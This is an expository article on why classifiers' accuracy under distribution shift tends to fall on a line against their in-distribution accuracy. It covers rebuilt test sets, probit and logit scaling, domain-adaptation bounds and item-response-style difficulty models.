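# Why accuracy on shifted data is often a linear function of in-distribution accuracy: the theoretical explanations

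## The linear pattern and what an explanation must account for

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Its developers usually test it on held-out examples from the same distribution as its training data, and the share it classifies correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. Data in use tend to differ from the training data, for example because another hospital stains its tissue slides differently or another camera trap points at a different patch of forest. The classifier's shifted accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when tested on the same task with data from such a different distribution, and it is usually lower than the in-distribution accuracy.

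Suppose researchers train many classifiers on the same data, test each one on in-distribution and shifted data, and plot each as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. For many pairs of test sets, the points lie close to a straight line, called the linear trend, which runs below the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. The definitions of the two accuracies don't require this pattern, and theorists have proposed several quite different explanations for it.

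### Slopes, scales and effective robustness

The line's slope is how much shifted accuracy rises per unit of in-distribution accuracy, and its intercept is its height where the horizontal coordinate is zero. R² is the share of the points' vertical variation that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point lies on the line.

All three numbers depend on the scale of the axes. Raw accuracy is confined to the range from 0 to 100%, so many papers stretch the axes with a probit or logit transform. The standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ(z), is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The probit is its inverse, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy a into the z for which Φ(z) = a. The logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), has much the same effect.

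| Accuracy | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| 84.1% | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 |

Both transforms stretch the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so a difference of one percentage point covers more distance there than near 50%. On the probit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to about 61%. A linear trend on probit axes has the form Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + v, with slope u and intercept v.

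A model's distance above or below the line can serve as a measure of its robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare two hypothetical models. Under a shift, one falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 90% to 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy but a much larger drop, so neither figure alone is enough to decide which model is more robust. They therefore fit a baseline β to ordinary models, where β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of a model with in-distribution accuracy x. A model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus β(x), so any model on the line has effective robustness zero, however accurate it is.

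### The rebuilt test sets

The linear pattern came to light in a study of whether years of tuning against the same few test sets had inflated the published scores of image classifiers. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They selected about 2,000 unused images from the larger pool that CIFAR-10 came from, matching the mix of search keywords behind each class. One author took the role of the original student annotator, and another reviewed the choices. They ran no classifiers on the new images until the set was complete, then tested 30 models. Standard networks that scored about 93% on the old test set scored about 85% on the new one, but the old scores still predicted the new ones well, along a line of slope 1.62 in raw accuracy.

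The follow-up, by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added 10,000 new images for ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes. The two new sets are now known as CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The fitted lines on raw axes were

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%
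- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

with 95% confidence intervals of 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19 for the slopes. For ResNet-152, a widely used network with 78.3% on the original ImageNet images, the formula gives 66.7%, and the measured figure was 67.0%. It does worse at the bottom of the range. A method from before the neural-network era scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new, where the formula gives 18.8%.

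Slopes above 1 are evidence against the suspicion that prompted the work, that tuning had fitted models to the old test images. If it had, the later and more heavily tuned models should have improved on the old set but stalled on the new one. Instead, they improved more on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's old score by the same amount, which their plot would not show, but they attribute most of the drop in accuracy to a difference between the distributions.

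For ImageNet, that difference depended on how the team selected the images. Crowdworkers had judged whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, and the share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. The team built three versions of the new test set from the same pool. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version that matched the original's selection frequencies, and 3.2 points lower for a version restricted to images with a frequency of at least 0.7. It was 2.1 points higher for a version made of the most frequently selected images. In all three versions, the models' new accuracies plotted against their original accuracies followed a line.

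Much of the ImageNet drop later proved to be an artefact. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out that selection frequencies were noisy because they came from only about ten crowdworkers per image. The candidate pool held many poor images, so a candidate's high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck than the same frequency for an original ImageNet image. Matching the measured frequencies therefore let in harder images. After new measurements with 40 workers per image and a correction for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. The bias explains much of the line's distance below the diagonal, but not why the points form a line.

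### The wider testbed and the facts to explain

A rebuilt test set is a very mild shift, and the early studies used mostly convolutional networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, widened both sides of the experiment, with more than 3,000 trained models and shifts that ranged from synthetic fog to satellite photographs from later years. Some of their linear fits, on probit axes:

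| Training data and shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on its own test images with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, tested on ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, tested on later years and the worst region (FMoW) | 162 | 0.984 |
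| Rendered household objects, tested under new lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photos, tested on new camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

These experiments leave a theory with four facts to reproduce.

1. One line serves very different classifiers. Nearest-neighbour methods, random forests and kernel machines share it with deep networks. When Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularisation and optimiser settings on CIFAR-10, or tested networks after every pass through the training data, the points stayed on the same line with R² of 0.99.
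2. The amount of in-distribution training data moves a model along the line and not off it. Models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set fell on the line of the models trained on all of it. Training on data from elsewhere can shift a model off the line, though it does not always do so.
3. The points fit a line better after a probit or logit transform than on raw axes.
4. Some shifts produce no line. On Camelyon17, a task of spotting tumours in tissue slides from an unseen hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Plain Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, against 0.99 for fog.

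The contrast between fog and noise is the hardest of these to explain. An argument that covered every shift would wrongly predict a line for Camelyon17.

Researchers have found more exceptions to the linear pattern, the fourth fact, since 2021. Miller and colleagues reported no shift on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse, but Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts in which the link between a document's source and its label changes. In-distribution accuracy on the worst-served group did not strongly predict the same measure after the shift, although the comparison covered only five training runs. However, an audit in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*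 (2026) found that most of the leading benchmarks for shifted data still show the linear pattern.

Language models show a closely related pattern. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on pairs of datasets. Loss on one dataset predicted loss on another along a smooth curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the model size or optimiser settings, or replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, hardly moved it.

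### Why the classical bounds do not help

Learning theory already had results that link accuracy on two distributions. The standard reference is Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For two-class problems, and leaving out a term for finite samples, their main bound states that every classifier h in a given family satisfies

error of h on shifted data ≤ error of h in-distribution + d/2 + λ.

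Here λ is the smallest sum of errors on the two distributions that any single classifier in the family achieves. The divergence d depends on how often two classifiers from the family disagree with each other. A pair's disagreement rate can differ between the two distributions, and d is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. On shifted data, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two classifiers disagree. This rate is at most d/2 higher than their in-distribution disagreement rate, which is at most the sum of their in-distribution errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the errors of h* on the two distributions sum to λ.

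The extra amount, d/2 + λ, is the same for every classifier in the family. Exchanging the two distributions gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the points on the scatter plot must lie within a band of constant width around the diagonal. Within that band, they could form a rising line, a shapeless cloud or even a falling line.

The ImageNet figures show how loose this kind of bound is. Accuracies fell by up to 14 points, so any valid bound of this shape must allow a gap of at least 14 points. A model at 78% could then score anywhere from 64% to 92% on the new images. ResNet-152 and Inception-v3, two networks of different design near that level, scored 67.0% and 66.1%. Miller and colleagues observe that such bounds make shifted accuracy predictable only when the allowed gap is so small that shifted and in-distribution accuracy are nearly equal. In the measurements, shifted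 accuracy is predictable even though it is far from in-distribution accuracy.

The bounds are correct, but they are guarantees for every classifier in the family, including ones that no training procedure would produce. Deriving a line requires a more specific assumption about the data or about what trained classifiers have in common.

### Correlated, monotone, linear

Papers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength. The weakest is that the two accuracies are correlated, meaning that models that do better on one distribution tend to do better on the other. Individual models can fall far from the trend even when the correlation is high, and the correlation depends on which examples are included when accuracy is averaged. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched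 shifted test sets for subsets on which the correlation breaks down. In a wildlife dataset with an overall correlation of 0.89, they found up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the shifted set, on which the correlation was −0.77 for the same models.

A stronger claim is that shifted accuracy is an increasing function of in-distribution accuracy, so that two models with equal in-distribution accuracy must also have equal shifted accuracy, up to a small tolerance. Miller and colleagues call this the "correlation property", though it requires more than correlation. It holds if, for some increasing function γ, every model's shifted accuracy lies within α of γ(in-distribution accuracy). The function need not be linear on any familiar scale. For example, ImageNet-A consists of images that a particular ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored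 near chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rose steeply among better models. The plot therefore bends, and fitting it took two line segments.

The strongest claim is that the relation is linear on a stated scale. Miller and colleagues conjecture this for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, with γ(a) = Φ(u · Φ⁻¹(a) + v) and a tolerance of one percentage point. Their conjecture covers models trained in the ordinary way on in-distribution data alone. A high R² is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting shifted accuracy, includes a case in which a few very inaccurate outliers produced a high R² although the predictions ranked the models badly. In another case, R² was low but the ranking was good, because the relation was increasing but curved.

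The scale matters because a line on probit axes is generally a curve on raw axes. Miller and colleagues illustrate this by mixing a classifier's answers with random guesses. Suppose a classifier scores 95.9% on the original CIFAR-10 test set and 89.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and a random guess replaces its answer half the time. A guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so the mixture scores about 53% and 50%. Varying the share of guesses traces a straight line on raw axes. But a probit line through two of Recht and colleagues' models, one at 93.5% and 85.2% and the other at 85.6% and 73.1%, predicts only about 37% shifted accuracy for a model at 53%, some 13 points below the mixture. Since classifiers off the probit line are this easy to build, whatever keeps trained classifiers on it must be a property of how they come to make their errors.

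## Why the points line up better on probit and logit axes

A straight line on raw axes soon predicts implausible scores when extended. The line for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 predicts that a model with 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 will score zero on CIFAR-10.1, yet guessing among the ten classes scores about 10% on either test set. Miller and colleagues explain that, in general, a bounded quantity can follow a sloping line only part of the way. The probit and logit scales are unbounded, so a line on them can continue indefinitely.

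### The slope on raw axes

Both transforms stretch the ends of the accuracy scale, which gives more weight to gains that remove a large share of the remaining errors. Going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of a classifier's remaining errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes only a fortieth. The first step is about four times as long as the second on the probit scale and between five and six times as long on the logit scale.

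This stretching changes the slope. Write x for in-distribution accuracy and y for shifted accuracy, and suppose that the models follow a probit line, Φ⁻¹(y) = u · Φ⁻¹(x) + v. The derivative of Φ⁻¹(a) is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(a)), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the density of the standard normal distribution. Differentiating both sides of the line and rearranging gives the slope on raw axes:

dy/dx = u · φ(Φ⁻¹(y)) / φ(Φ⁻¹(x))

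The density φ is highest at zero, which corresponds to 50% accuracy, and falls away on both sides. With u = 1, the raw slope therefore exceeds 1 wherever the shifted accuracy is closer to 50% than the in-distribution accuracy. Take u = 1 and v = −0.4:

| In-distribution accuracy | Its probit | Probit minus 0.4 | Shifted accuracy | Raw slope at this point | Shifted errors ÷ in-distribution errors |
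|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.15 | 44.2% | 1.02 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 67.1% | 1.29 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81.1% | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.24 | 89.3% | 1.78 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.93 | 97.3% | 2.34 | 2.7 |

These invented values are close to a real case. Recht and colleagues list the accuracies of 34 CIFAR-10 models on the old and new test sets. A least-squares line through the raw accuracies has a slope of 1.69, while one through the probits of those accuracies has a slope of about 0.96 and an intercept of about −0.41.

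Whether better models are also more robust then depends on the scale. Recht and colleagues concluded from the slope on raw accuracy axes that robustness improves with accuracy. This is true in percentage points, since the gap between the two accuracies in the table shrinks from 16 points to less than 2. But the ratio of a model's error rate on shifted data to its original error rate nearly doubles over the same range, so by that measure better models are less robust. Recht and colleagues' argument against overfitting to the old test images holds regardless of scale, because a plateau in the later models' accuracy on the new images would still be visible after any increasing transform.

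*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) gives a recent example using language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. For six models with scores on both, the fitted slope was 0.976 on logit axes, 1.043 on probit axes, 1.312 on raw axes and 1.984 on logarithmic axes. Depending on the axes, an analyst could report that gains carry over one for one or that they nearly double. Six models are too few to settle much (the 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.793 to 1.159), and the exams differ in content and answer format, so this is not a clean case of distribution shift.

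### How much the fit improves

Two groups have reported R² for the same models on different axes. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) compared three scales in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* before choosing one to measure effective robustness. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, also tried fitting the raw accuracies with a line that changes slope once.

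| Test sets and source | Raw | Probit | Logit | Raw, two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Andreassen and colleagues | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.998 | – |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues | 0.984 | 0.995 | 0.996 | – |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra | 0.988 | 0.998 | – | 0.997 |

The improvement looks small because the raw fits are already good. In terms of what the line leaves unexplained, it is a reduction by a factor of between three and ten. Still, R² on different axes measures shares of different quantities, so predicted accuracies make a fairer comparison. Published lines exist for all three scales on ImageNetV2. The raw line is Recht and colleagues' own. The probit line comes from Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, who fitted it to about 50 pretrained networks, and the logit line from Andreassen and colleagues.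 Applied to five of Recht and colleagues' models, they give:

| Model | Original accuracy | Raw line | Probit line | Logit line | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 43.9% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 18.8% | 25.1% | 25.8% | 24.1% |

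Between 74% and 83% accuracy, the choice of axes hardly matters, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over so short a range. For the weakest model, the raw line is more than five points too low, while the probit line is off by only one point. The probit line comes this close even though Baek and colleagues fitted only neural networks, all far more accurate than this model.

A two-piece line on raw accuracy axes fits about as well as a single line on probit axes. Mania and Sra put the break at the sixth least accurate of their 66 models, and the R² was within 0.0004 of the probit fit. On these data alone, the probit line is simpler, since it needs one slope rather than two slopes and a break point. Mania and Sra still suspect that two-piece lines may be the more general pattern, citing the two-piece fit that Taori and colleagues used for ImageNet-A.

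### Probit or logit

The probit and logit transforms are almost proportional over most of the range. The logit of an accuracy is 1.60 times its probit just above 50%, 1.65 times at 80%, 1.71 times at 90% and 1.98 times at 99%. If the ratio were constant, every probit line would also be a logit line with the same slope and an intercept larger in magnitude. The ImageNetV2 fits come close to this, with a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 on probit axes, and 0.923 and −0.490 on logit axes.

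A logit line can be drawn to meet the worked example's probit line (u = 1, v = −0.4) at in-distribution accuracies of 60% and 90%. At 80% and at 95%, the two lines' shifted accuracies then differ by less than half a point. At 99%, the probit line gives a shifted error rate of 2.7% and the logit line 2.4%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such a rate is about 0.16 points, so one model's result could barely distinguish the two lines. The difference is larger at low in-distribution accuracy. At 10%, the probit line gives a shifted accuracy of 4.6% and the logit line 6.4%.

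On CIFAR-10, the relationship may be closer to linear on logit axes than on probit axes. All 34 of Recht and colleagues' models score above 83% on the original test set, and a logit line through them has a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.51. Andreassen and colleagues added several low-accuracy models to nearly the same collection and found almost the same line, with a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of −0.47. The probit slope varies more, from 0.96 among the high-accuracy models to 0.84 in a much larger collection of neural networks that Baek and colleagues fitted. A slope that changes with the range of models suggests that the relationship is still curved, though the two probit fits also include different kinds of model. For ImageNet, the published fits don't clearly favour either scale.

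### Published slopes and intercepts

Baek and colleagues report probit fits for eight shifts, using at least 150 networks for every shift except ImageNetV2. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the shifted accuracy on the fitted line for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy.

| Shift | Slope u | Intercept v | R² | Line's value at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 69% |
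| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 64% |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | 0.995 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | 0.974 | 64% |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 69% |
| Satellite images, later years (FMoW) | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 74% |
| Wildlife photos, new camera traps (iWildCam) | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | – |
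| Tissue slides, new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | – |

For the six shifts with a clear line, every probit slope is between 0.76 and 0.95 and every intercept is negative. A theory that predicts a probit slope above 1 for shifts of this kind would be wrong, however large the raw slopes are. The third digit of these slopes means little, because the CIFAR-10.1 slope is 0.84 for one collection of models and 0.96 for another. Costa's probit slope of 1.043 for MMLU and MMLU-Pro is above this range, but six models are too few to be confident that the true slope is outside it.

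Rescaling the axes can't make the Camelyon17 points fall on a line, because some models with the same in-distribution accuracy have different shifted accuracies, and they would still differ after rescaling.

### Guessing at one end, noise at the other

Neither transform accounts for chance level. A classifier that guesses at random among K equally common classes scores 1/K on both distributions, so its point lies on the diagonal. In a two-class task, that point is at 50%, the middle of both scales. Its probit is −1.28 with ten classes and −3.09 with ImageNet's thousand, which is far below that of any model in the ImageNet fits.

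The four CIFAR-10 lines in the table nevertheless pass almost exactly through chance, giving shifted accuracies of 9.8%, 10.2%, 9.7% and 10.3% for a model at 10%. They differ mainly in steepness, so the slope u nearly determines the intercept v, which is close to −1.28 · (1 − u) in each case. If the collection includes networks that learned almost nothing, those networks would pull any fitted line towards the chance point, and the lines' closeness to chance would then reflect the choice of models as much as the shifts. The line through Recht and colleagues' strong models alone misses chance badly, giving a shifted accuracy of 5% for a model at 10%.

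In two-class tasks the problem is more serious. A line with v = −0.4 would put a guessing program at 34% on the shifted data, well below the 50% that guessing achieves, so either the intercept must be near zero or the line must bend before it reaches chance. Weak models also fall off the line on some ImageNet shifts. Miller and colleagues added three low-accuracy models to the ImageNet plots. On ImageNetV2, all three fell near the line fitted to standard networks, but the line predicted their accuracy less well on ImageNet-A, on a set of video frames, and on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual positions. For the satellite images, they dropped models below 10% accuracy as too noisy.

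Near 100% accuracy, the probit scale magnifies sampling error. An accuracy a measured on n images has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n), which shrinks as a approaches 100%. Converting it to probit units means dividing by φ(Φ⁻¹(a)), which shrinks faster, so the error grows. With 2,000 test images, the size of CIFAR-10.1, the standard error falls from 1.1 percentage points at 50% accuracy to 0.2 points at 99%, but rises from 0.03 to 0.08 in probit units. Recht and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model scored 95.5% on the new images (95% interval 94.5% to 96.4%), and their weakest scored 67.9% (65.9% to 70.0%). The best model's interval is less than half as wide as the weakest's in percentage points but nearly twice as wide in probits. An ordinary least-squares fit on transformed axes gives the noisiest points, at the top, the same weight as the rest.

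A perfect score has no finite probit or logit. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of right and wrong answers before taking the logit, as *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, does for its pass rates. A model with 20 right answers out of 20 then gets a logit of 3.7, and one with 2,000 out of 2,000 gets 8.3. A perfect model's position on the plot therefore depends on the size of the test set, and so does any slope fitted using such models.

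### What a straight line on transformed axes proves

If a single number s determines both of a model's accuracies, and both rise with s, then each axis can be rescaled to plot every accuracy at the s that produces it. All the models then lie on the diagonal, whatever the shape of the two original relations. Finding some pair of scales that straightens the points therefore shows only that shifted accuracy increases with in-distribution accuracy.

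For a single shift, requiring the same scale on both axes adds almost no further restriction. Let γ(a) be the shifted accuracy of a model with in-distribution accuracy a, and suppose that γ is continuous, increasing and below a everywhere between 0 and 100%. If γ(90%) is 81%, we can choose any increasing scale between 81% and 90% with a total length of one unit, then extend it in both directions so that γ(a) always sits one unit below a. With this scale on both axes, γ becomes a straight line with slope 1 and intercept −1. The rule used to extend the scale is called Abel's equation, and it has infinitely many solutions.

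A scale built to straighten the curve for one shift will generally leave the curve for another bent, so a better test is whether the same scale works for several shifts. Without any adjustment, the probit scale gives an R² of at least 0.97 on six shifts with clearly different slopes, including rebuilt test sets, artificial weather and satellite images from later years. This evidence is somewhat weaker than six independent successes would be, because four of the shifts start from the same CIFAR-10 test images and R² can also be high on raw axes.

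The evidence also supports a family of S-shaped curves more than the normal distribution in particular. The logit passes the same test on the two shifts for which Andreassen and colleagues report it. Recht and colleagues, who derive a probit line from a model of example difficulty, call their use of the normal curve "somewhat arbitrary", and the exact theory of ridge-regularised linear classifiers leads to a third scale, based on the logarithm of a tangent. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit might be "fortuitous", a by-product of the errors that models share. A theory therefore gains little support from predicting a probit line specifically. It would gain more from correctly predicting the slope and which shifts produce no line, because those predictions are harder to get right by accident.

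## Models in which every example has a difficulty and every classifier a skill

The simplest explanation for the line is that the shifted test set contains more hard examples, and that examples that are hard for one classifier are hard for all of them. Recht and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this idea in each of their two studies. The model in the CIFAR-10 study gives a line on raw axes, and the one in the ImageNet study gives a line on probit axes.

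### Two groups of examples

The CIFAR-10 model supposes that each test set mixes easy and hard examples. A classifier with error rate e on the easy ones has error rate κe on the hard ones, with the same κ for every classifier. If hard examples make up a share p of the original test set and q of the new one, then

- original error = (1 − p) · e + p · κe = (1 + (κ − 1)p) · e
- new error = (1 + (κ − 1)q) · e

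Dividing one by the other removes e, the only quantity that differs between classifiers. The new error is therefore R times the original error, where R = (1 + (κ − 1)q) / (1 + (κ − 1)p). In terms of accuracy,

new accuracy = R · original accuracy − (R − 1)

which is a straight line on raw axes with slope R. Take κ = 5, and let the share of hard examples rise from 10% to 30%. A classifier with 95% accuracy on easy examples gets 75% of the hard ones right, so it scores 93% on the original set and 89% on the new one. One with 98% on easy examples scores 97.2% and 95.6%. The slope is 1.57, although no individual image has become harder.

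This line must pass through the point where both accuracies are 100%, because a constant multiple of zero errors is zero. The measured lines miss that point. At 100% accuracy on the original test set, the raw CIFAR-10 line gives 96.3% on the new one, and the ImageNet line gives 90.8%. The ratio of errors also isn't constant. On CIFAR-10, an AlexNet's error rate rose from 18.0% to 31.1%, a factor of 1.7, while the error rate of DARC, a much more accurate network, rose from 3.4% to 10.5%, a factor of 3.1.

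A looser version, in which accuracy on hard examples can be any linear function of accuracy on easy ones, fits better. Both test accuracies are still linear in the same quantity, but the line no longer has to pass through 100%. However, this version derives a linear relation between the test accuracies by assuming one between accuracy on the two groups, and that assumption can fail. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 classifiers on each of six datasets made of a majority and a minority group, in proportions such as 90 to 10, and tested them on an equal mix. Accuracy on the minority group was a curved function of accuracy on the majority group, so the two test accuracies also followed a curve. The curvature was slight on three datasets and strong on the three whose training data contained a spurious feature.

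Recht and colleagues offered the two-group model only as an "illustrative example", and noted that real test sets have a more complex composition.

### A continuous range of difficulty

In their ImageNet study, they replaced the two groups with a continuous scale of difficulty. Every example has a difficulty τ, and every classifier has a skill s, which is the same on both test sets. A classifier labels an example correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84% when skill is one unit higher and 16% when it is one unit lower. Within a test set, difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ².

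A trained classifier normally gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so the probability Φ(s − τ) is best read as the fraction of images with difficulty τ that the classifier gets right. Deriving the classifier's accuracy then takes four steps.

1. Let Z be a standard normal variable, independent of τ. By the definition of Φ, the probability that Z is below s − τ is Φ(s − τ). So the classifier is right with the same probability as the event Z < s − τ, or equivalently τ + Z < s.
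2. Averaged over the test set, accuracy is the probability that τ + Z < s when both τ and Z vary.
3. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, and their means and variances add. So τ + Z has mean μ and variance σ² + 1.
4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit of the accuracy is therefore (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. Call the in-distribution probit x and the shifted probit y, and give the two test sets the parameters μ₁, σ₁ and μ₂, σ₂. Solving the first equation for skill gives s = μ₁ + x · √(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the second gives

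y = (s − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1) = u · x + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). Skill has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line, whatever its design.

### What moves the slope and the intercept

Suppose the shift makes every example harder by the same amount, so that μ rises and σ stays fixed. Then u = 1, and the line is parallel to the diagonal on probit axes. If σ = 1 and μ rises by 0.57, then v = −0.57/√2, or about −0.4, which gives the invented line used earlier to compare the axes. If μ₁ = 0, a classifier of skill 1.19 scores 80% on the original examples and 67.1% on the shifted ones. The line fitted to Recht and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 classifiers is close to this case, with a slope of about 0.96 and an intercept of about −0.41.

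The same rise in difficulty lowers accuracy less when difficulties vary widely, because fewer examples have a difficulty close to the classifier's skill. With σ = 3 on both sets, the intercept is only −0.18.

If the spread changes too, the slope changes. In the table, σ₂ varies while μ₁ = 0, σ₁ = 1 and the rise of 0.57 stay fixed.

| σ₂ | Slope u | Intercept v | Shifted accuracy at 60% in-distribution | At 80% | At 95% |
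|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | −0.51 | 42.6% | 71.2% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 44.2% | 67.1% | 89.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | −0.31 | 45.4% | 63.5% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 46.3% | 61.0% | 78.4% |

A wider spread of difficulty adds very easy examples, which raise the accuracy of weak classifiers, and very hard ones, which lower the accuracy of strong classifiers. All four lines cross where shifted accuracy is 50%, because skill there equals the mean difficulty of the shifted set and the spread makes no difference.

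In this model, the published probit slopes of 0.76 to 0.95 mean that difficulty varies more in the shifted sets than in the original ones, but accuracies alone don't show how much more. The ImageNetV2 line, with slope 0.946 and intercept −0.309, follows if σ rises from 1 to 1.11 and μ rises by 0.46, or if σ rises from 2 to 2.14 and μ rises by 0.73. The model can reproduce any rising line with suitable parameters. It therefore predicts that the points will fall on a straight line on probit axes, but it can't predict the slope or intercept without an independent measurement of difficulty.

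The best evidence for the model in the ImageNet study is that the team could move the line up or down by selecting images that crowdworkers recognised more or less readily. Even so, Recht and colleagues stress that the model "should not be seen as the true explanation" and hope it will prompt experiments on how test distributions vary. Images that are harder for classifiers also need not be harder for people. When nine graduate students labelled the images that the most classifiers had missed in the old and new CIFAR-10 sets, their average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

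### The same equations in psychometrics

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, have used these equations since the middle of the twentieth century. In item response theory, each test-taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the probability of a correct answer. The version with the normal curve Φ is called the normal-ogive model, and the simplest version with a logistic curve is called the Rasch model. Replacing test-takers with classifiers and questions with images gives Recht and colleagues' success probabilities.

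Lord (1952), in *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test*, concluded that a test with questions of varied difficulty separates people near any one ability level less well than a test whose questions all suit that level. Similarly, in the Gaussian difficulty model, one extra unit of skill raises the probit of accuracy by 1/√(σ² + 1), which shrinks as difficulty becomes more varied.

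Exam boards face the linear-trend problem when they issue a new version of a test and need to know which scores on the two versions are equivalent. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, describe the standard solution, which is to find the ability that corresponds to a given expected score on one version and compute the expected score at that ability on the other. In their example, expected scores of 40, 45 and 50 on the easier version correspond to 37.8, 43.3 and 48.7 on the harder one. The gap narrows as scores rise, as it does in plots of classifiers' raw accuracies. They quote Lord's later remark that such a relation is "necessarily nonlinear, because of floor and ceiling effects".

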